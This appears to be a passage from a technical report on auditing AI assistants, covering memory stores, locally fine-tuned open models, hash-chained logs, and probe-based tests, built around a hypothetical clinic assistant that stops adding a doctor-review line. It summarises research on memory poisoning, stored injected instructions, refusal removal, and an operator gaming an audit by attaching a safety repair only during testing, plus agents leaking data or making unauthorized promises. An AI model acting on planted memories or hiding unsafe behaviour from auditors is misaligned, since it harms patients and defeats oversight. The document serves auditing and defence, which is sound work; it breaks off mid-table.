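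The tool also simplifies the policies by reducing every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant" to the task, partly because companies describe their purposes loosely. In RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, Zheng calls the policies "often too high level" and asks for more specific ones.

Slowdown is a smaller problem. AudAgent added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to tasks that took two to four seconds, plus a few seconds when it first started.

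AudAgent can't see what a company does with data after receiving it, which is its main limitation for an auditor. It estimates retention from how long an item keeps reappearing in the local traffic, so a provider that promised to delete data after 30 days and secretly kept it for a year would pass. AudAgent also needs access to traffic that phone makers deliberately protect, so it couldn't be used on Siri without Apple's help. It checks where data goes, and an auditor would need other tests to find out how stored data changes an assistant's replies.

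### Why willing users can mislead

An auditor who wants to know how common a problem is might ask many users for their records, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. With Recall export, the auditor would reach only people in the EEA who own a Copilot+ PC, turned Recall on, kept their export code and are willing to share snapshots of their screen with a stranger.

Suppose a share h of all users have a harmful memory, and that a share a of them agree to take part, compared with a share b of everyone else. The proportion of volunteers with the problem is

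ha / (ha + (1 − h)b)

If 10% of users have the problem, and 10% of those users agree to share their records compared with 30% of other users, only 3.6% of volunteers will have the problem. People whose assistants have absorbed something embarrassing might well be less willing to share. If the two rates were reversed, because people with a complaint are keener to help, the figure would be 25%.

Recruiting more people doesn't help. With 1,000 volunteers in the first case, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.4% to 4.7%, which looks precise but excludes the true figure of 10%.

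The auditor can calculate how large the error could be. If a share r of the people invited take part, and a share v of those participants have the problem, the true share among everyone invited lies between rv and rv + (1 − r). In the first case, 28% take part, so the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 73%. The auditor can narrow this range only by persuading more invitees to take part or by making assumptions about those who refuse.

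A small group of volunteers can still prove that a problem exists, because one well-documented case is enough. A tool that returns only test results would probably be better for estimating how common the problem is, since more people would agree to share a count than their screenshots.

### Backups, resets and new devices

A backup can preserve evidence, but one made in September doesn't show what was on the doctor's phone in June if the doctor deleted it in between. Apple uses iCloud Backup to help people restore or replace a device, according to its account privacy notice. Under the standard settings, Apple has the keys to these backups but not to end-to-end encrypted data. If the user turns on Advanced Data Protection, Apple can't read the backups either.

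Restoring the doctor's data to another phone may not restore the assistant's behaviour. The new phone may rebuild its index from the apps instead of copying the old one. It may also run a different model if it has a different amount of memory. iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini* reports that Apple has a model with 3 billion weights for devices with 8 GB of memory and one with 20 billion for devices with 12 GB. An auditor should test the original phone where possible and otherwise use one of the same type with the same software version.

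Recall's snapshots don't move to a new PC through the cloud. Resetting Recall deletes them, although folders the user has already exported survive. On phones with the Siri software covered by Apple's February notice, turning off both Siri and Dictation deleted the transcripts on the device, so a user who turns off a misbehaving assistant may destroy evidence of what it did.

Repairing a computer can leave it with records from different times. *Fixing a broken Windows 11 PC just got easier* (Endicott, 2026) describes a Windows tool that returns the whole system to an earlier state without erasing personal files, so an older version of Windows may end up running alongside newer documents. The auditor should ask for the date of every repair, and has to find out whether the repair also returned Recall's database to an earlier state or left it unchanged.

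A cooperative user should act before the next update or automatic deletion. The doctor should set Siri to keep conversations forever, turn off automatic deletion in any Google account involved and raise Recall's storage limit. The doctor should then write down the device model, software version and assistant's settings, make any available exports, and keep the old phone when the new one arrives.

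## Finding and examining locally fine-tuned open models

A habit that starts in a memory store can end up in a model's weights. In autumn, the clinic replaces its commercial model with an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and runs it on a computer in the back office. A contractor trains it further on about 1,000 past exchanges with patients to write in the clinic's style. Many of the replies lack the line about a doctor's review, so the model learns to leave it out, and deleting every memory file would no longer bring it back.

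The clinic now runs the model itself, so no outside company has logs of its calls. An auditor has to find the model's weights, identify which base model they came from and test them.

### What LoRA adds to a model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, instead freezes the original matrices and trains two much smaller ones alongside each matrix that the trainer wants to change:

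W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is an original matrix with n_out rows and n_in columns, and W′ is the version the tuned model uses. B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) explains that the constant α controls the strength of the change. With r = 16 and α = 32, the model adds 2BA to W.

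*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the total number of weights in B and A as r(n_in + n_out). A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, and a rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Adapters for 128 such matrices have 16.8 million weights in total and take up about 34 MB at two bytes per weight, whereas a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB.

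The contractor could therefore put the clinic's adapter on any memory stick, or lose it while routinely deleting old files. The auditor also needs the settings stored with the adapter. Without α, the auditor might run the adapter at the wrong strength, and attaching the adapter to a different version of the base model would produce a system that the clinic never used.

### Why an auditor has to test an adapter

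An auditor can't read an adapter entry by entry the way they can read a memory note. Even comparing two adapter files is difficult, because multiplying B by an invertible r × r matrix and A by that matrix's inverse may change every number while leaving the product BA the same.

Measuring a model's internal activity doesn't yet replace testing it. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared the refusal direction, an internal pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, in 20 tuned models and their base models. How far this pattern had shifted was only weakly related to how much a model's test scores had fallen. In one model, the pattern at layer 28 matched the original perfectly because the adapter had changed only layers 48 to 63.

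Testing is simplest when the adapter is still a separate file, because the auditor can send the model the same messages with and without the adapter and compare the replies.

The contractor may instead have merged the adapter into the base model, which *DAgent* (2025) describes as the alternative to using it as a plug-in. Merging adds the adapter's change, (α/r)BA, to the base weights W and saves only the result, W′. The merged file has the same size and layout as the base model, so nothing in its structure shows that anyone changed it. An auditor with the exact base model can subtract W from W′ to recover the change, apart from small rounding errors, and can then switch it off. But if the contractor merged two adapters, one for tone and one for prescriptions, the subtraction gives only their sum. Publishers also release merged models. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution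 with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), which studies how to test claimed ancestry, had to use the merged version of Nvidia's OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B because Nvidia had published no other.

Compression makes tracing harder. People often shrink a model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. The rounding error can be larger than the adapter's change, so subtracting the base model gives a mixture of the two. Quantization can also alter behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) cites experiments in which models compressed to two bits per weight had more safety vulnerabilities than models compressed to four or eight. An auditor should test the compressed file that the clinic ran and use the contractor's uncompressed files to trace its origin.

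### Whom to ask for the pieces

The auditor can start with the agent framework's settings, which contain the address where the framework sends model calls. An address on the clinic's own network indicates a local model. The command that starts the model usually names the weight files and any adapters. Some server software can switch adapters between requests, so the auditor should also ask for any log of which adapter handled each request.

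| Party | What it may hold | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The person who trained the model | Training examples, code and settings; the adapter; earlier versions; test results | Records of later use |
| A hosted fine-tuning service | Uploaded examples, settings and dates; the tuned weights, which the customer may be unable to download | The reasons for choosing the examples |
| A model-sharing site | Published files and their history; the publisher's account; upload dates | Training data that nobody uploaded |
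| A cloud host | Payment records and rental dates; for a time, copies of disks | Knowledge of which files matter |
| The base model's developer | The original weights and the results of its own safety tests | The tuned copy |

The auditor would start with the contractor. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for finding and repairing safety loss, describes the developer who did the fine-tuning as best placed to measure that loss. The contractor may also have the training examples, which are ordinary text. The auditor could sort these by date and see the review line disappear from the replies.

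Screening the examples for harmful content would not have caught this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that software can filter out openly harmful examples, but that harmless-looking ones that weaken safety usually get through.

The auditor should ask for every version the clinic used. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examines how results vary when the same training is repeated, and points out that the results for one trained version don't describe the next. For training jobs like the ones it studied, a full audit took only minutes to hours of computing, so getting access is likely to be the greater obstacle.

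If the contractor published the model on a sharing site, the site's records can help date it. Hugging Face provides each model's creation time, download count and tags, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models there. The oldest models' creation times are unreliable because the site later gave them all the same date.

#### What the licence lets the developer demand

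The developer of an open model has little power to obtain the clinic's copy. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone who passes on a modified copy must include the licence and mark the files they changed, but they don't have to tell Alibaba. These requirements don't apply to a clinic that keeps its copy to itself.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 is stricter, requiring users to follow an acceptable use policy and anyone who distributes a tuned version to begin its name with "Llama". But three of the seven Llama 3.2 models from other publishers in Han and Takahashi's main tests have names that begin with another word. Meta apparently doesn't enforce this term closely, even though it is easy to check.

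Neither licence gives the developer a right to inspect a tuned model or see its training data. Meta can terminate the licence of a user who breaks its terms, but the user must then delete the model, which would destroy the evidence. An auditor should therefore obtain a copy before asking Meta to act.

A developer could write stronger licence terms. SafeTune's licence, for example, allows free use for audits and prohibits uses that weaken the safety of deployed models. A developer could similarly require anyone who tunes its model to keep the adapter and training records for a year, but it couldn't enforce this against the clinic without first finding out that the clinic's copy existed.

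### How well publishers document ancestry

Public models give auditors some idea of what records to expect. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one made by training, compressing or merging another model's weights. A model that shares only another model's design or code doesn't count.

On 7 January 2026, Hugging Face listed 845 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, along with 617 adapters, 230 compressed versions and 25 merges. Han and Takahashi collected fine-tuned versions and adapters for this and three other small base models, and later did the same for two larger ones. They then checked whether each model card, the publisher's description of the model, gave the task, the training method, the training data and any safety measures or intentions.

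| Base models | Derived models found | Cards naming the training data | Cards mentioning safety | Cards with all four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models with 1–2 billion weights | 2,688 | 362 (13%) | 147 (5%) | 65 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 815 (24%) | 324 (10%) | 213 (6%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 57 (43%) | 12 (9%) | 4 (3%) |

The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the researchers discarded cards without certain keywords and had a language model read the rest, and either step could miss a relevant sentence. On the other hand, they could find only models whose publishers had tagged the base model.

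*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how often the text of a model card identifies the base model when the card's structured header, which may name it, is missing. A simple program that extracted model names from the text found the correct base model for 54.3% of 2,055 derived models. For the rest, an auditor would need the header, the publisher's help or a comparison of the weights.

Researchers are developing ways to infer a model's ancestry from the model itself. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to reconstruct a whole family tree, but assumes that no intermediate model is missing. That assumption would fail if the contractor had started from a private model made for another clinic. No one has counted such private models, since their owners never publish them.

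### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when, as here, the contractor meant no harm and neither the training data nor its purpose was dangerous. The size of the effect varies, and fine-tuning sometimes strengthens refusal instead.

Fraser and colleagues tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and Alpaca, two general collections of instructions and answers. They used 14,624 pairs from a version of each collection without safety-related questions. They passed the data through each model five times and repeated each training run with five random seeds. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and measured the share of requests that each model fulfilled.

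In all four combinations of model and data, the model fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests after tuning. The random seed also had a large effect. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A contractor who tested one run could easily misjudge how the next would behave.

The researchers then trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Its score rose much less, which suggests that most of the earlier increase came from new content in the data, not from the training procedure itself. The clinic's replies would be new content for its open model, because a different model and the clinic's staff wrote them.

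Later work by the same group gave a less uniform result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four models on harmless tasks and sent them 1,840 unsafe prompts. They used Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-classification model, to classify the replies. The table gives the percentage classified as harmful for the version that did best at each task.

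| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.39 | 5.11 | 27.01 | 6.80 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 11.23 | 6.93 | 8.46 | 7.03 |
| Science10k: science questions with reasoning | 10.76 | 3.62 | 14.15 | 5.71 |
| ARC: multiple-choice science | 10.65 | 6.51 | 48.74 | 35.76 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no reading questions | 17.14 | 7.78 | 5.18 | 7.10 |

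The harmful share rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in the other five. The two largest increases are probably measurement errors. After training on ARC, which requires one-letter answers, the Qwen models often replied to unsafe prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Some of the BoolQ figures may have the same problem.

The choice of test could also reverse the conclusion. After training on GSM8K, the Llama 8B model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts. As the Llama 1B model trained on Alpaca, its share of harmful replies fell between the first and fifth passes through the data, while the share of requests it fulfilled rose overall. A model can comply with a request and still write something harmless, which may partly explain why the earlier study found more consistent damage.

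The researchers in both studies tuned their own models. Han and Takahashi instead tested models that other people had published, on 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. The table shows how some of these models changed from their base models, in points on a 100-point scale. A minus sign means a worse result.

| Model | Purpose or training | Safety | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests |
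|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| Abliterated | Removal of refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| hh_harmful | Training on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Use of tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

A model's stated purpose was a poor predictor of its change in safety. The model trained on content-safety data lost over seven times as many safety points as the one whose publisher had set out to remove refusals. Six of the nine small models scored lower on safety than their base and three scored higher, excluding the two deliberately unsafe models and an original Meta model included for comparison. The group was small and hand-picked, and the researchers gave every model the same instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have restrained some of them.

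Models tuned for medicine, which a clinic might well choose, show a similar split. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Overall, medical tuning had no significant safety benefit.

An auditor therefore can't rely on the developer's safety results for the base model, or assume that tuning made the clinic's copy worse. The copy needs its own tests on more than one benchmark, and somebody should read a sample of its replies. General safety tests would also miss the clinic's fault, because a polite reply without the review line looks harmless. Finding that fault requires testing the copy with prescription requests.

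#### Repairs that an operator can remove

Han and Takahashi also propose a way to restore safety lost in tuning. They calculate a safety direction from the base model and turn it into a rank-1 adapter, which works on many models tuned from the same base without further training. On the Llama 3.2 models, the adapter raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points lost in tuning.

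The repair is useful, but an operator could attach it for an audit and remove it the next day. The auditor should record a hash of every weight file and adapter in use during the tests and compare them with hashes of the files the system loads in normal service. A repair can also make the model worse at its intended task, which might give an operator good reason to leave it off. SafeLoRA, a different method that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, cut the harmful share for the Llama 8B model trained on mathematics from 6.93% to 2.50% at its safest setting, but accuracy fell from 68% to 50%.

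### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. If the contractor counted as a provider, an auditor could expect records of the modification and its training data to exist. The Act doesn't specify how large a modification has to be to make someone a provider, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Act's lack of a clear definition of a model adds to the uncertainty.

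Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The indicative threshold for such a change is one third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gave this fraction in April 2026 and added that most fine-tuning would fall below it.

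A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. If the contractor's 1,000 exchanges average 1,000 tokens and the model goes through them ten times, it processes 10 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, the calculation is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

LoRA needs somewhat fewer, because it doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights. If the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, that took

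6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

One third of this is 2.4 × 10²³, or 500,000 times the contractor's total. To reach the threshold, the contractor would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Even the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is roughly 70,000 times the compute the contractor used.

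The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data requires more compute on a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify and said its approach might change as the technology develops. When a customer tunes a model through a hosted service, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights.

Compute is a poor indicator of the changes that a safety auditor cares about. Fraser and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on their training pairs in five passes. Even if each pair had been 1,000 tokens long, this would have taken only about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the lower fixed threshold. Yet the model fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests afterwards.

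A small modification could still count as significant under the guidelines, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines aren't legally binding. In practice, though, the clinic's contractor would almost certainly not count as a provider of a general-purpose model. Other duties under the Act may apply to the clinic's system, but this rule gives the contractor no reason to keep the training examples or the adapter. The clinic should require both in its contract before the work begins.

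## Testing a recovered copy

The memory service has now sent the auditor the clinic's records, and the clinic has supplied the assistant's instructions and settings. The auditor can use them to rebuild the assistant on a separate computer and find out whether its memory made it leave out the review line. The test has six steps:

1. Verify the copy. Look for missing or altered records.
2. Rebuild the system with the same model version, instructions, retrieval settings and tools.
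3. Freeze writes, so that no test message becomes a new memory.
4. Run fixed test inputs, called probes, with and without memory.
5. Repeat the same probes on earlier snapshots.
6. Attribute the differences. Remove or reword individual memories and see which of them changes the replies.

### Missing and altered records

The auditor begins by checking each file against the hash that the holder sent on the day of capture.

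A hash chain can also reveal some earlier changes. Each entry's hash covers the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), i, x_i)

Here x_i is entry number i and H is the hash function. If somebody alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and replacing that hash breaks the link to entry 51. *aiAuthZ* (2026) presents a system for controlling what agents may do, with a checker that distinguishes a gap in the numbering, a broken link and an altered entry. The system can also erase private text after a retention period without breaking the chain, because each hash covers a digest of the text, not the text itself. An auditor can therefore still check the log of a holder that has erased patients' messages for privacy.

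A chain can pass this check even after somebody has removed its last entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genetic design, points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Whoever controls the log can also rewrite it from any point and recalculate the later hashes. To detect either change, the auditor needs the latest hash and the number of entries from someone who doesn't control the log. The clinic could have sent both to its lawyer every week. The recorder in *NovaFabric* adds a trusted timestamp, which shows that the record existed by that date.

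None of this helps with an event that the software never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its guarantees. The auditor should therefore compare the memory service's records with the model provider's logs and the clinic's sent messages. A single authentic reply without the review line proves that the assistant left it out at least once. If every logged reply includes the line, the assistant may still have left it out of a reply that was never logged.

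Memories can also change without tampering. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several rounds of summarising, the memory describes the user as loving very spicy food. They propose keeping the original messages in a log that nobody can edit and periodically correcting the memory against it. Their framework is conceptual and they report no tests of it, but an auditor can compare the memory with the original messages by hand.

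### Rebuilding and freezing the system

The auditor should first replay some logged requests. If the service recorded which eight facts a search returned in June and the copy returns a different eight, the embedding model or the retrieval settings are probably wrong.

The model version matters just as much, because some models act on a stored instruction that others ignore. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) found that GPT-5 acted on one such instruction in 1 of 10 runs and GPT-5.1 in all 10.

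To freeze writes, the auditor turns off memory extraction, automatic expiry and any background cleanup, and replaces live tools with recorded or simulated ones. This may not be enough, because some systems rank memories partly by how recently they were retrieved, so one search can affect the next. Starting every run from a fresh copy is safest. The auditor should set the test computer's clock to the date of the snapshot. Otherwise, by December, software that favours recent memories will treat everything in a June snapshot as six months older than it was when the snapshot was taken.

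### Tests with and without memory

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested how an assistant's safety changes as ordinary memories accumulate. They first ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering January 2000 to August 2001. Unsafe replies piled up both with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the energy company approached collapse. Counting failures over time therefore isn't enough to measure memory's effect.

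The researchers' trigger-probe protocol keeps the test messages fixed and changes only the memory. At each checkpoint, they reset the agent, fed it the first part of a stream of messages to build up its memory, and then sent it 40 probes with the memory set to read-only. The next checkpoint used 200 more messages from the stream and the same 40 probes.

The researchers also sent each probe to the same model with the same settings but no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if an AI judge found the reply unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. Violations included leaking private information and making unauthorized promises.

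The researchers compared eight memory designs, which differ in how much they keep, how far back they search and whether they summarise. They used real Enron mailboxes and two artificial streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient stories and one for a university registrar's office. None of the artificial messages was an attack.

Violation rates generally rose as memory grew. On the artificial streams, they reached roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for Long-Term Memory, Generative Agents, Self-Controlled Memory and MemTree, which search broadly and keep material for a long time. Short-Term Memory, which favours recent messages, stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. The other three designs were Full Memory, MemoryBank and MemGPT. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in the same order.

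Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved original text. In one case, the memory software had summarised two emails about severance payments, one of £15,000 and one of £25,000, as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

The researchers chose the probes from harmless messages that had caused a violation in at least one design during a pilot run, so these rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in real use. A random set of messages showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

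The AI judge also reported too many violations. A person checked 855 pairs of replies and agreed with only 81 of the 161 that the judge had labelled as memory-induced violations, but found none that it had missed. The person agreed with 62% of the labels for the medical stream and 29% for the university one. If those proportions held throughout, a reported rate of 0.4 would correspond to a true rate of about 0.25 on the medical stream and 0.12 on the university one. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes don't depend on how much memory has accumulated, so the upward trend is real. That seems plausible, but they infer it from the kinds of mistake they found, and a fuller memory may give a judge more to misread.

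The researchers shuffled the stream, first in blocks of 50 messages and then message by message, to test whether the order of messages mattered. The upward trend mostly remained after both shuffles, so the content of the memory was its main cause. But MemTree's rate fell substantially after the message-by-message shuffle, so an auditor who rebuilds a store from old conversations should keep them in their original order.

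#### OpenClaw and SecLaw

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar file-based agent, SecLaw. In each of 20 programming tasks, the agent's memory contained a note describing an unsafe way of working, such as a routine that exposes passwords. The researchers kept the note the same but surrounded it with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of ordinary work history.

The violation rate rose with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and agent tested. It rose most with Claude Haiku 4.5 and least with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. Each rate comes from 20 probes, so the difference is between two failures and six, which chance could easily produce. No agent warned the user about the unsafe behaviour.

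The researchers replaced the passwords with unique strings and searched for those strings in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and its tool calls, so these tests needed no AI judge. An auditor of the clinic's assistant could similarly add an invented patient to the copied memory and search for that patient's details in replies to other people.

#### Choosing requests to replay

The clinic's logs may contain thousands of requests, and replaying all of them with and without memory would take a lot of compute. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that predicts a violation from the request and the retrieved memories, before the model writes a reply. For example, it checks for memories about someone other than the person in the request.

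On new test messages, the monitor caught 97.0% of memory-induced violations in the medical stream and 98.4% in the university stream. Judging by its other reported scores, only about 54% of its warnings in the medical stream and 40% in the university stream were correct. The monitor is therefore useful for choosing which requests to replay first, but a warning alone doesn't establish that a violation occurred.

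### How many probes to run

Suppose the auditor sends 40 patients' messages to the rebuilt assistant and 12 replies lack the review line, a rate of 0.3. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary between samples of this size, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/40) = 0.072

or about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 44%.

If no reply fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading. The auditor should instead find the highest true rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For n probes, that is

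p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Probes with no failures | Upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A copy that passes all 20 probes could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 14%. At that rate, if the clinic answers 20 prescription requests a week, nearly three of the replies would be faulty.

These limits apply only to the kind of message the auditor sampled. To estimate how often the clinic's patients get a faulty reply, the auditor should draw messages at random from the clinic's past requests. Messages that seem likely to cause trouble are better for finding faults, but the auditor should report results from them separately.

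Sending one message five times doesn't count as five probes, because the replies will probably be similar. With n messages and m runs of each, the effective sample size is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the replies to the same message are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. If the auditor runs 40 messages five times each and ρ is 0.5, the 200 replies are worth only about 67 independent ones. A few repeats help to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation, but after that the auditor gains more from new messages.

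Both versions of the assistant receive the same messages, so the auditor can compare their replies in pairs. Suppose the auditor runs each message once with memory and once without. For nine messages, the reply loses the review line only when memory is on. For one, it loses the line only when memory is off, and the rest give the same result both times. If memory made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen 2.1% of the time. For nine to two, the figure is 6.5%, which is weaker evidence than many auditors would accept. The same method works for comparing two snapshots.

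### A neutral memory as a second comparison

Adding any text to a model's input can change its output, so a difference in output between full and empty memory doesn't prove that the memory's content caused it. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by running each test three times: with no memory, with neutral memories about the user's personal life, and with memories that showed a tendency such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories matched the ones showing a tendency in length and style.

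The researchers measured the settings that an agent chose when it used a tool. In one of their 105 scenarios, the agent had a memory that the user liked to skim novels, and it chose a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. Across all eight models, memories like this moved 38% to 83% of the important settings to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. A test of only the wording of the agent's replies could have missed the change. At the clinic, the auditor should therefore also compare the settings in the agent's commands, such as the length of an appointment or whether to send a reminder.

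The high rates come from a worst-case test. A language model generated each scenario and revised it over four attempts to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove that overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

The effect also persisted when Mem0 or one of two other memory programs stored and retrieved the memories. These programs often dropped the personal context and kept the preference as a general instruction, much as the clinic's memory service turned a remark about one patient into a rule for all patients.

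Dabas and colleagues scanned the descriptions of 6,062 public tools for vulnerable settings and flagged 608. They then tried to cause the problem in copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the others. One of the affected settings controlled whether a software project was private or public.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still above the 0.07 rate with neutral memories. If the clinic adds such an instruction as a repair, the auditor should repeat the test.

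### Finding the memory responsible

Once the auditor knows that memory changes the replies, the next step is to find which memory does it. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, remove one retrieved memory, run the request again and calculate

effect of memory i = harm with the full store − harm without memory i

They leave the store unchanged until they have scored every memory, so the order of the tests doesn't affect the result. They combine this score with a second one for memories that contradict others on similar subjects.

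The researchers tested the method on stores in which an attacker's memories made up 15% or 20% of the total. On a question-answering task with GPT-4o, removing the highest-scoring memories cut the attack's success rate from 70% to zero. When the same number were removed at random, the rate was 74%. With a DeepSeek model, removing the highest-scoring memories cut the rate from 70% to 10%. Planted attacks may be easier to find than the clinic's note, which looks like an ordinary office rule.

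If nobody logged which memories the original system retrieved, the auditor can run the search again on the copy, as Tan and colleagues suggest. The result is reliable only to the extent that the copy's retrieval settings match the original's.

Removing a memory may cause the search to put another one in its place. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewording the memory. A language model takes out the suspect instruction and keeps the rest, so the clinic's note might become "The clinic handles repeat prescriptions." The agent then continues from the same point with each version, using the same tools and random seed. The researchers record whether the agent's next action changes, whether an attack or a rule violation disappears, and whether a failed task now succeeds. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. More repeats brought no further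 improvement in their tests.

This takes many runs. If the service returns eight facts per request, testing each one three times takes 3 × (8 + 1) = 27 runs, or 1,080 for 40 messages. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model on the results of such replays to predict which memories are harmful. Used as a live defence, it cut the success rate of one attack from 77.4% to 3.3% and added about 1.5 seconds per task. Direct replay took roughly 20 times as long.

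The predictor is less suitable as evidence. On the hardest of three benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it flagged 55% of the harmful memories at a setting that also flagged 10% of the rest. Only about 4% of the memories were harmful, so roughly four in five of its flags would be wrong. An auditor with time to replay memories should use the predictor only to decide which to replay first.

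Testing memories one at a time can miss those that act together. If the clinic's store contains two notes with the same rule, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look harmless. The auditor should also remove groups of similar notes. Testing every pair among eight facts takes another 28 comparisons, so it is quicker to remove half of them at a time and narrow down.

Testing many memories also produces false alarms. If the auditor tests 20 harmless memories and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The auditor should retest any flagged memory on new messages to confirm the result.

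An assistant can also follow an outdated rule when nothing is missing from the store. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions with all the necessary facts in the input. It failed 36, and two AI judges agreed that in 16 of those it had used outdated or incomplete information. Human reviewers tended to attribute failures to this cause less often. If the clinic's assistant follows an old rule, the auditor should check whether the new one was in the input before reporting a missing record.

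### Whether restoring an instruction file restores behaviour

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, used GPT-4.1 mini to test whether restoring an agent's old instruction file is enough to undo the effects of a bad edit. The original instructions asked for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited ones asked for short, decisive answers. While following the edited instructions, the agent also built up memories of users who preferred speed and confidence. Another model then scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as deciding whether to install a security update with incomplete information.

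| Instructions | Memory | Score for decisiveness |
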